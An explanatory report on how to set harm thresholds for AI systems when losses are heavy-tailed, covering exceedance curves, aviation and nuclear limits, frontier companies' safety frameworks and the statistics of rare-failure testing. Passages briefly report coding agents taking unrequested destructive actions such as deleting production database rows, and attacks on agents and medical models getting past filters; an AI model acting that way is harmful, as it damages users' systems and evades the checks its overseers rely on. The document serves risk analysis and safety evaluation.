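# Setting AI harm thresholds when losses follow heavy-tailed distributions

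## Harm thresholds and heavy-tailed losses

A harm threshold is a limit on the probability or expected size of harm from an AI system. If an estimate exceeds the limit, the developer must not release the system, or the system must not take the proposed action. This yes-or-no decision is called gating. Other industries have used such limits for decades. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the US aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent safe flight and landing.

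An aircraft engineer can estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure from the failure rates of parts. Nobody has comparable rates for the harms that matter most to a decision about AI, such as a large biological attack planned with a model's help or the loss of control over a capable system, because they have never happened. Someone must still make the decision on a given date. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) sorts possible catastrophes into those that have occurred, those that analysts have imagined but nobody has seen, and those that nobody has imagined, and argues that many harms from frontier AI belong in the last group. An evaluator cannot give even a bad probability estimate for harms in that group, because there is no described event to estimate.

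### What the decision covers

A decision to release a model covers every later use of it. Koessler and colleagues point out that releasing a model means accepting some level of risk, whether or not the developer has stated a limit. In their example, the developer accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor obtains a biological weapon by following the model's instructions.

Approving a deployment for a year is a narrower decision than approving an open-ended release. It covers a model with its prompts, tools, permissions and safeguards in one setting, and the approval can lapse. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes that a named authority approve such a system for a fixed period and review it when a component on which the evidence depends changes. Nobody has yet tested whether this improves decisions, but a fixed period at least defines the time over which to estimate the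 probability of harm, which an open-ended release does not.

A gate can also apply to each action. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has worked this way by default for most individual subscribers since August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a classifier checks every tool call and blocks those it classes as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. In a trial with 1,053 paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands the experimenters planted, while the testers caught 13.6%.

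The classifier returns a verdict and no probability. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) describes a theoretical method by which a gate might use one. The method starts with a set of candidate theories of the world. For each one, it multiplies the theory's current weight by the chance of harm the theory predicts for the action. It then divides the largest product by an error allowance times the starting weight of the true theory, which gives an upper bound on the probability of harm. With an error allowance of 5% and a starting weight of 1%, this division makes the largest product 2,000 times bigger, so the gate would block almost everything except actions for which every theory that still carries weight predicts almost no chance of harm.

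A harm limit set at one level, such as a single action, does not carry over to another, such as a whole service. If a gate caps each action's chance of serious harm at one in a million, a service that takes ten million actions a year should expect up to ten serious harms a year. This bound holds even if the failures are linked, because expected values still add, but the chance of a very bad year depends heavily on whether many failures share one cause.

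Averaging harm over an agent's steps can hide a high chance of harm per run. *G-CARB* (2026) proves that the rate of harm per executed step can stay within a limit while the chance that a whole run causes harm exceeds it. For example, if the limit is 1%, each run has 100 steps, and 30% of runs cause harm on their last step, then even the harmful runs have a rate of exactly 1% per step, which is within the limit.

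### What the threshold limits

The limit must also specify which quantity it restricts. A limit on the probability of a stated harm, such as one chance in 100,000 a year of an accident that kills ten people or more, requires only one number from the evaluator, but it treats ten deaths and ten million alike. A limit on expected harm applies to the sum of all possible harms, each weighted by its probability, so a certain loss of one life counts the same as a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing 10,000 lives. A limit on the 1-in-N loss sets N and caps the loss that outcomes exceed only once in N times.

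The exceedance probability is the chance, per year or per use, that a loss is larger than a stated size. The return period is one divided by the annual exceedance probability, so a 1-in-200-year loss has a 0.5% chance each year. When there are many systems, the wait for the first such loss can be much shorter than the return period suggests. Across 200 independent deployments, each with its own 1-in-200-year loss, the chance that at least one suffers it within the year is 63%.

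Koessler and colleagues observe that regulators who limit deaths usually set a maximum frequency for each of several death tolls, in effect drawing a line that the whole exceedance curve must stay under. This requires more knowledge than setting a limit for a single death toll. Where nobody can defend a loss curve, Srivastava suggests that the evaluator describe a severe but plausible scenario, work out the loss, and ask whether the organisation could withstand it, without assigning the scenario a probability.

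### Heavy tails

A loss distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of a large loss falls more slowly than exponentially as the loss grows. Under an exponential tail, each further million dollars of loss cuts the exceedance probability by the same factor. Under a power law, it takes each further doubling to do that. In symbols, P(X > x) is proportional to x^(−a), and a is the tail exponent. (Some heavy tails, such as the lognormal, are lighter than any power law and have no such exponent.)

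A loss ten times as large is about 32 times rarer if the exponent is 1.5, but only ten times rarer if it is 1. With an exponent of 1, the larger size offsets the rarity, so losses between 10 and 100 add as much to the expected harm as losses between 1 and 10, as do losses between 100 and 1,000, and the sum grows without limit. The mean is therefore infinite if the exponent is 1 or less, and the variance is infinite if it is 2 or less.

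Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and of excesses over high levels, describes how heavy a tail is with a shape parameter, xi. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) explains that if the distribution of excesses settles into a single form as the level rises, that form is the generalized Pareto distribution. When xi is zero, this distribution is exponential. When xi is positive, it has a power-law tail with exponent 1/xi, so the mean is infinite if xi is at least 1, and the variance is infinite if xi is at least 1/2.

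Any real record of losses has a finite average. But *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* explains that when the underlying distribution has an infinite mean, this average varies enormously from one sample to the next and is no reliable guide to future losses. Money and people are finite, so true losses have a ceiling and therefore a finite mean. Chen and Wang accept the ceiling but argue that a model with an imposed bound can give varying or misleading results. For example, with an exponent of 0.65 and a smallest loss of 1, the mean is about 358 if losses are capped at a million and about 4,030 if they are capped at a billion. The expected harm therefore depends mostly on the ceiling, which ordinary losses do not reveal.

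Exponents that low are common in disaster data. Chen and Wang collect estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for nuclear accidents and cyber losses, about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, and 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquakes.

The case for heavy tails is more conjectural for AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, warns that without much effort to control extreme risks, rare and severe events could come to dominate the expected loss. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, offers a mechanism based on a toy model. In the model, a system stays harmless while some parameter, such as the intensity of attacks on it, remains below a tipping point, and jumps to a damaging state once random fluctuations push the parameter past that point. The damage can then follow a power law, but this result depends largely on assuming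 either that the damage grows without bound close to the tipping point or that the parameter itself has a heavy tail. The model gives a reason to take heavy tails seriously, but it contains no data from AI systems and so provides no estimate of the power law's exponent.

### Curves that agree until they matter

Suppose that losses from some AI service, in millions of dollars, follow a power law with exponent 1.5 starting at 1. One loss in 100 then exceeds about 21.5. An exponential curve that also starts at 1 can pass through the same 1-in-100 loss. The table adds a hybrid, which follows the power law up to 21.5 and then continues as an exponential with the same slope at that point.

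| Curve | Median loss | 1-in-100 loss | 1-in-10,000 loss | 1-in-a-million loss | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, exponent 1.5 | 1.6 | 21.5 | 464 | 10,000 | 3.0 |
| Exponential | 4.1 | 21.5 | 42 | 63 | 5.5 |
| Hybrid | 1.6 | 21.5 | 88 | 154 | 2.7 |

If the service has about 50 incidents a year, the 1-in-10,000 loss is roughly a 1-in-200-year event. A threshold that caps that loss at 100 would block the service under the power law and allow it under either of the other curves. Capping the mean loss at 4 instead would reverse the result for two of the curves, allowing the service under the power law and blocking it under the exponential, whose ordinary losses are larger.

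A few dozen losses would be enough to tell the plain exponential from the power law, since their medians are far apart. The hybrid is harder to tell from the power law because the two differ only in the largest 1% of losses. A record of 300 losses includes only about three that large, which is too few to show which curve is right, even though the 1-in-a-million loss differs between the two by a factor of 65.

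In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) ran a test of this kind on artificial data drawn from a lognormal, an exponential, and a power law with the same tail exponent (they give the density exponent, 2.5, which is one higher). With 100 observations or fewer, their test could not rule out a power law for any of the three. The service in the example would need a record of about 10,000 losses to collect 100 beyond 21.5. Extending the curve that fits the ordinary cases does not solve this problem. Human height closely follows a normal distribution to within two or three standard deviations of the average, but the same curve underestimates how extreme the tallest and shortest people are, as *Forecasting extreme outcomes* notes.

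The share of expected harm that comes from losses larger than any yet observed depends on the power law's exponent, a. If the mean is finite, the largest fraction P of losses accounts for a share P^((a−1)/a) of the total. The largest 1 in 10,000 losses account for about 5% of expected harm at an exponent of 1.5 and about 43% at 1.1. For the largest 1 in 300, which a record of 300 losses would contain about once, the shares are 15% and 60%. The common warning that most expected harm lies beyond anything yet observed is therefore correct for exponents near 1 but too strong for 1.5, at least once a few hundred losses have been recorded.

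### How often and how bad

These curves give the size of a loss once a loss has occurred. How often one occurs is a separate question, and Carpenter and colleagues keep the two apart with a standard insurance model, in which the total loss over a period is a random number of events, each with a random size. Srivastava divides the problem further, so that a safeguard can get credit for stopping a failure before it hurts anyone:

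expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × expected severity, given harm

Most tests of AI systems address only the first factor, frequency. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 (79%) rely mainly or wholly on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify their levels on principled grounds. Even as a measure of frequency, a pass/fail rate applies to the test prompts and is a poor guide to how often failures occur in use. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused similar shares of self-harm prompts (97.8%) and hateful prompts (95.1%). But when Yu and colleagues weighted the failures by how common each kind of request is in real conversations, the estimated exposure was about 1 in 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hate.

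An attack-success rate can understate or overstate the severity of harm. In an experiment in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), a filter on an agent's tools cut the rate to zero, yet one episode, 2% of the total, still reached level 4 on a graded scale of harm because the attack got through by another channel. *MPIB* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that slip malicious instructions to medical language models, found the opposite error. When the instruction came directly from the user, the rate of moderate-or-worse outcomes was close to the rate of high-severity harm. When it came indirectly, many more of the counted successes were moderate faults of framing, citation or formatting, so the broader rate overstated serious harm, and no single factor converts frequency into severity even within this benchmark.

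*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends reporting severity separately from compliance. It also recommends plotting successes against the number of repeated requests, since a risk that is low per attempt may not stay low over a thousand attempts.

Anthropic's data on Claude Code come closer to an exceedance curve. The company used a model to grade the harm in flagged sessions from 0, a reversible change on the user's own machine, to 10, irreversible harm across a whole company. Level 7 corresponds to deleting rows from a production database. Harm at level 7 or above, which the user had not explicitly requested, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These shares are not rates for ordinary use, because the sample included only sessions flagged by a safety system. The grades also have no unit. A 10 might be five times as harmful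 as a 7, or five thousand times, and the expected harm under either mode depends on that ratio.

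## What existing thresholds ask evaluators to know

Aviation and nuclear regulators limit the probability of a stated harm over a stated period. In the figures that Koessler and colleagues cite, the UK nuclear regulator treats the risk of killing a member of the public as unacceptable above 10^-4 (1 in 10,000) per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below 10^-6 (1 in a million). In between, a common rule requires the operator to keep reducing the risk until the cost of the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The US aviation limit of 10^-9 per flight-hour looks far stricter because it is stated per hour rather than per year. An aircraft that flew continuously for a year at that limit would have about a 1-in-114,000 chance of a catastrophic failure, which lies between the two nuclear figures.

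### How engineers show that a design meets a limit

No manufacturer could confirm a rate of 10^-9 per flight-hour by test flying, since a billion flight-hours is 114,000 years in the air. Engineers calculate the rate from failures that are common enough to count. They use a fault tree, which traces an accident back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Suppose a crew loses control only if three independent hydraulic systems fail in the same hour, and each fails about once in 1,000 hours. Multiplying the three rates gives 10^-9, and engineers can measure each one in tens of thousands of hours of service.

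The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. If one hydraulic failure in 100 has a cause that disables all three systems at once, the true rate is about 10^-5 per hour, or 10,000 times the limit.

Nuclear engineers add an event tree, which runs forwards from an initial fault and branches according to whether each safety system works. If a cooling pipe breaks once every 100 years, emergency cooling fails once in 1,000 times, and the containment building fails once in 100, the chance of a radioactive release by that route is 10^-7 a year. The analyst adds up the chances for all the routes and works out the risk to people nearby. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace the method to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first to apply both kinds of tree on a large scale. They consider it poorly suited to large language models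 because it assumes that analysts can list in advance the ways a system fails. A language model works in open-ended settings, its reasoning is opaque, and it can fail in ways that hide the error.

Established industries also offer no single threshold to copy for AI. Many regulators use 10^-6 a year as the threshold for an individual's risk of death, but Koessler and colleagues report a survey in which the limits for an accident killing 1,000 people vary widely. UK rules on transporting dangerous substances allow a frequency of 10^-6 a year, while Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels allow only 10^-11.

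### Laws that state a severity

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the two main US state laws on frontier AI, set a severity threshold for catastrophic risk but no maximum probability. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), both define a catastrophic risk as one of contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than one billion dollars in damage. California's definition covers only "foreseeable and material" risks, which sets a condition on probability but gives no number. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing such risks and fines them for breaking it, but the paper points out that the law sets no minimum that all frameworks must meet.

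The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, goes further on procedure. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk and decide whether the risk is acceptable. They choose their own criteria, normally measurable tiers of model capability, to which they may add risk estimates. They may express estimates in words. The Code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues note that it does not define the term and that experts do not agree on what it means.

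Adding a probability to the US definitions would make them usable as limits, but with heavy-tailed losses it still wouldn't determine the expected harm. Suppose a regulator allowed a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of a loss above $1 billion. If such losses follow a power law with exponent a, their average size is a/(a−1) billion dollars, which is $3 billion when a is 1.5 and $11 billion when a is 1.1. Two systems that both just meet the limit could therefore have expected annual losses from these events of $300,000 and $1.1 million.

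### What the companies' frameworks specify

Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, took effect in July 2026. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025 and Google DeepMind's from September 2025. Anterola and colleagues still treated both as current in July 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned systems, and automated research. A model crosses one of the weapons thresholds if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the world's few hundred leading specialists to develop a new weapon capable of causing a catastrophe at least comparable to COVID-19. Past this threshold, Anthropic recommends that any developer make a strong argument that attackers will not become "significantly more likely" to cause such a catastrophe, but it does not quantify "significantly". Anthropic also says it cannot yet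 specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. An earlier version included cyberattacks without setting a threshold, and Anthropic dropped the category in February 2026.

OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do. A model is rated "High" if, for example, it automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is rated "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help. It is also rated Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

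Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on outcomes. A model reaches it by helping attackers enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Of the three, this threshold comes closest to combining probability and severity, but the company gives a figure for neither. Anterola and colleagues observe that a model could be High under OpenAI's framework without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold.

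| Rule | Severity | Probability | What the evaluator must establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation | Failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 10^-9 per flight-hour | A calculated probability |
| UK nuclear | Death of a member of the public | 10^-4 and 10^-6 per plant-year | A calculated probability |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | No number | Whatever the developer's own framework requires |
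| EU Code | No number | The developer's estimate, in words or figures | Usually a tier of capability |
| Anthropic | "Catastrophic"; COVID-19 is the yardstick for new weapons | "Significantly more likely" | A capability or, for AI research, possibly a rate of progress |
| OpenAI | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | No number | A capability |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe", with no number | No number | Added expected harm |

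The severity figures are too far apart to share one probability limit, and converting a limit from one figure to another requires knowing the tail exponent. For example, OpenAI's "hundreds of billions" could mean 200 billion dollars. A 1-in-10,000 limit on losses above one billion dollars is then equivalent to a limit of 1 in 2 million on losses above 200 billion if the exponent is 1, or 1 in 28 million if it is 1.5.

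*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies in December 2025 against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. No company expressed the risk it would tolerate as a probability combined with a severity. Meta scored highest for defining a risk tolerance of any kind, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. Almost all the others scored below 10%. xAI earned credit for specifying a harm of more than 100 deaths or over one billion dollars in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, but it gave no probability. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%.

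These scores measure companies' written policies, which may differ from what the companies do, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. A low score also doesn't prove evasion. If nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophe to within a factor of 100, publishing a limit of 10^-6 would have improved a company's score without making the company any safer.

Companies still have to reach a conclusion about risk, and they mostly state it in words. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that its new risk reports would quantify risk across its deployed models. The headline claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, are that the expected harm from known misalignment is "low" and that severe and pervasive unknown misalignment is "very unlikely". One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in a million, and a nuclear regulator would treat those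 probabilities in opposite ways.

### Deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds

Koessler and colleagues propose deriving capability thresholds from harm thresholds, which they call risk thresholds. A company or regulator first sets the risk threshold. Analysts then build a risk model, which traces the steps from a capability to the harm, and use it to find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the threshold. This level becomes the capability threshold, and evaluators test models against it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the same order in ordinary risk management, where people settle how much risk is acceptable before they analyse the risk.

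The middle step requires a great deal of knowledge. Suppose the limit is an extra 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a large biological attack, and ten groups a year would attempt one with the model's help. To stay within the limit, the model must not raise each group's chance of success by more than about 1 in 100,000. Evaluators have to decide which score on a biology test corresponds to that increase, but no feasible trial comparing people with and without the model could detect so small a difference. Anterola and colleagues attempted such calculations for cyberattacks, using parameters they mostly set themselves, and found the evidence on biological attacks too limited to support any estimate.

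Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform, but not determine, decisions about whether to release a system and where to set capability thresholds. There have been few past incidents, so estimates depend on risk modeling and expert judgment, which are less reliable than incident data. Relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their systems can do, and governments, which have intelligence on who might misuse them. If estimates alone determined decisions, companies would have a reason to produce low ones, and the uncertainty would give them room to do so. One remedy is to ask separate assessors about separate steps of an attack, so that no single assessor controls the final estimate. Another is to attach a milder consequence to exceeding the risk limit than automatically blocking the release, such as requiring the company to notify its board or a regulator,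 or to run further tests.

Capability thresholds are attractive because evaluators can test for them today. Anterola and colleagues propose a cyberattack threshold that would require extra safeguards once a model completes all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network. GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, in 6 of 10. No model before 2026 had done so. The proposal sets the computing budget at 100 million tokens, because a model that fails with that budget may succeed with a larger one.

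The proposal counts a model as over the threshold only when the lower end of a confidence interval for its success rate is above zero. This is meant to prevent one lucky run from putting a model over the threshold, but with the exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval the proposal specifies, a single success always puts the lower end above zero. One success in ten attempts, for example, gives a 95% interval that starts at about 0.25%. A rule that required a lower bound of, say, 2% would need two successes in ten.

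A more basic weakness is that capability is only a proxy for harm, which also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, what resources they have, and how well prepared society is. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies may set thresholds that are too strict if they consider only whether a capability could cause a catastrophe, and not how likely one is. Thresholds can also be too lax, because a modest capability in a model used by a million people may do more harm than a greater one available to a hundred vetted researchers. Thresholds in different domains may correspond to very different levels of risk without anyone noticing, because capabilities in biology and in hacking have no common unit.

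### Marginal risk

Cyberattacks and attempts to build biological weapons would happen even without AI. For such harms, Koessler and colleagues prefer to limit marginal risk, the increase in risk that a system causes. They want this increase measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

Measuring an increase in risk can be harder than measuring the total. If the chance of some attack is 1% a year without the model and the limit is an extra 0.01 percentage points, the evaluator has to tell 1.00% from 1.01%. The increase also depends on the baseline. A new model may add little risk in a world that already has its competitors' models, but a great deal in a world without them. Koessler and colleagues leave the choice of baseline open, but they see a danger in counting systems that competitors are expected to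 release, since each company could then justify its own recklessness by predicting that others will be reckless. Small increases also add up. If a threshold allows each release to add 1 in 100,000 to the annual chance of a catastrophe, 20 releases could together add 1 in 5,000.

Anthropic's policy allows arguments from marginal risk under certain conditions, none of which sets a maximum for total risk. When industry-wide risk is high and the company relies partly on such an argument to go ahead, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and explain how this affected the decision. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. Anthropic has also promised to say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms.

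### Thresholds crossed in 2026

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is one of the few in any company's framework that includes a number. A model meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Because progress compounds, doubling the rate means squaring the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, if computing power and algorithms together normally produce a 9-fold gain in a year, the threshold is a gain of about 81-fold.

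In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out that its models had crossed an earlier version of this threshold took more subjective judgment than it would like. In its August risk report, the company wrote that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. It was fairly confident that the speed-up in 2025 had causes other than AI, but believed that its models had since been a key factor in maintaining the faster pace. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to the private version of that report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models of mid-July had plausibly crossed the threshold, although most researchers involved at both organisations leaned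 towards thinking they had not.

METR then estimated how much AI R&D at Anthropic had accelerated as of October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports the estimate as roughly twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of that evidence could plausibly be read in several ways. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner quotes the company as saying that the decision reflected what it expected from future models and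 its overall rate of progress, not what it had observed from current models.

Research speed is much easier to observe than a catastrophe because it produces data every month. Even so, the outside estimate was too imprecise to show whether the company was above or below 2, and a forecast settled the question. Forecasting has an advantage because measurements of progress lag behind the research that produces it, but outsiders cannot check this forecast.

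The threshold also does not measure danger. METR thought the July models might have crossed it but agreed with Anthropic that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. Crossing the threshold does not necessarily stop development, either. Anthropic plans stronger security, logging of all critical development work and outside review, but it commits to delaying development only in certain cases, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised in the first version of the policy to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready before its models reached the next level.

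For cyberattacks, evaluators had test results. According to Anterola and colleagues, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute independently identified a meaningful capability threshold when GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview became the first models to fully complete the simulated network attack. But the same paper cautions that success in a controlled simulation is not a direct estimate of success in real cybercrime. To estimate an exceedance probability from these results, an evaluator would also need to know how many attackers could get past the safeguards, how often defenders would stop them, and how large the resulting losses would be.

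## How much data an estimate of a rare harm needs

An evaluator who cannot calculate a failure rate from the rates of smaller failures can try to measure it by running the system many times and counting the failures. For the most dangerous behaviours, the count is often zero. The true rate could still be above zero, but a short calculation gives the highest rate that remains credible.

### Tests that find no failure

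Suppose that each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance equals 5%. At any higher rate, a clean result would have been less than a 1-in-20 event. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

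upper bound on p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence bound on a failure rate at about 3/n after n trials with no failures. A bound of 10^-6 per trial therefore takes three million trials without a failure, and a bound of 10^-9 per hour takes three billion hours without one, or about 340,000 years. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so a tester who sees one needs 4.7 million trials in total to support the same 10^-6 bound.

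Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to tests in which people or programs try to provoke harmful output from a model. A model that passes all 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, could still fail on up to 0.57% of such prompts, or one in 174. Passing all 2,100 items in the largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined would lower this bound to 0.14%. A model that truly fails on one prompt in 1,000 would get through AdvBench without a failure 59% of the time.

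The strength of the evidence from a clean result depends on which failure rates are being compared. A run of 520 clean prompts is nearly 14 times likelier if a model fails on 0.5% of prompts than if it fails on 1%, which is substantial evidence for the lower rate, but only 1.3 times likelier at 0.05% than at 0.1%. Kaur also connects the amount of evidence needed to the stakes. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay should require a result at least 100 times likelier at the lower rate. Meeting that standard takes 915 clean prompts to separate 1% from 0.5%, and about 92,000 to separate 0.01% from 0.005%.

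These bounds apply only to how often failures happen. After three million trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be one in a million. If a failure would cost $1 billion, the expected loss could still be $1,000 per use.

### Software that must almost never fail

Aviation and nuclear engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* describes a flight-control system allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions, which gives a mean time to failure of about 10^10 hours. The first failure would take 1.1 million years, on average, to appear in tests of one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies tested at once.

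Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, examined two possible shortcuts. The first is to repair each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an experimental program they analysed, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after one repair to 0.0008 after six. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. The last would appear so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years of running the program in real time.

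The other shortcut is redundancy. Three teams write separate versions of the program, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million executions, and the failures are independent, two of the three fail on the same execution about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs, and versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

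An engineer also cannot confirm by testing that versions fail independently at the low failure rates that matter. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of about 300. An AI developer runs the same risk by multiplying the miss rate of a model's refusals by that of a separate filter, since an unusual prompt may defeat both.

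Systems that receive few inputs and can be tested much faster than they operate are an exception. A system that receives one input a day and processes it in a tenth of a second could complete enough tests for the billion-mission standard in about 1.3 years. Language models have some of this advantage because developers can run many copies in parallel. However, someone must also decide whether each output was correct, and Butler and Finelli observe that this often takes longer than running the program.

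Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a period without failures. If the observer starts by treating all failure rates as equally plausible, then after T hours without a failure they should assign a probability of T/(T + t) to the system surviving another t hours. The odds of it surviving another T hours are therefore even, so the observer must see a billion hours without a failure before giving even odds to a billion more.

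According to Littlewood and Strigini, the aviation requirement of 10^-9 per hour excluded software faults. Under the certification guidance of the time, no available method could estimate the probability of software errors with enough confidence, so certification relied on good development practice instead. Under UK nuclear guidance, designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so they had to add separate safety systems if they needed a lower rate. In the early 1990s, then, the industries that AI policy papers cite as models of numerical risk limits did not claim to measure whether complex software met such limits.

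### How far other evidence can relax the limit

Testers usually know something about a system before they test it. They may know how the developers built it, how similar systems performed, or that a simple, well-understood safeguard backs it up. Bayesian statistics lets them express this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the failure rate that they choose before the test and update with the results.

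Littlewood and Strigini calculated how strong a prior an observer needs to conclude, after 1,000 hours of failure-free testing, that a system has even odds of running for a million hours. In their example, the observer would have to give this a probability of 46% before the test, and the test raises that figure by only four percentage points.

A good record with earlier products can justify only a moderately strong prior. If a development method has produced n acceptable systems out of n, and the observer began with no view about its success rate, the next system has an (n + 1)/(n + 2) probability of being acceptable. After ten successes out of ten, the next system still has a 1-in-12 chance of falling short. This calculation also assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, which is doubtful for an AI model with capabilities its predecessors lacked. Littlewood and Strigini found that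 combining such a record with a long clean test gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

US drivers have about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal accident to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe. Kalra and Paddock used similar calculations in *Driving to Safety* and concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence of safety before release.

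Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) calculated how much a prior would change that distance in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. The assessor needs to state only one belief, such as 90% confidence that the cars are already 100 times safer than human drivers. The method then assumes the least favourable prior consistent with that belief, which puts the other 10% of the probability at the limit. The required distance falls to 69 million miles with 90% initial confidence, and is 476 million with only 10%.

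The confident assessor needs less testing than the sceptic because they start from different odds. Confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and 95% means 19 to 1, so the confident assessor needs the test only to roughly double the odds. The sceptic starts at 1 to 9 and needs the test to multiply the odds by 171. But the strong prior reduces the required testing only by a factor of four, and a test of a few thousand prompts is about 1,000 times too small for a 10^-6 limit. Zhao and colleagues had a reason to consider such a prior, because engineers can verify a simple subsystem that stops the car even if they cannot verify its learned driving functions. A developer who relies on having trained a model to avoid causing harm has no comparable component to inspect.

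### Correlated prompts and adaptive users

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but benchmarks often contain many prompts written from one template, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the rest. To correct for this, statisticians divide the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of prompts per template and r is the correlation between their outcomes. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 520 prompts then provide about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

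Sampling more responses to the same prompts does not replace testing more prompts. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 81.7% of prompt-model pairs produced no failure in three samples, while a small minority produced most of the failures. If a benchmark omits the few prompts on which a model is unreliable, resampling the others will not reveal those failures.

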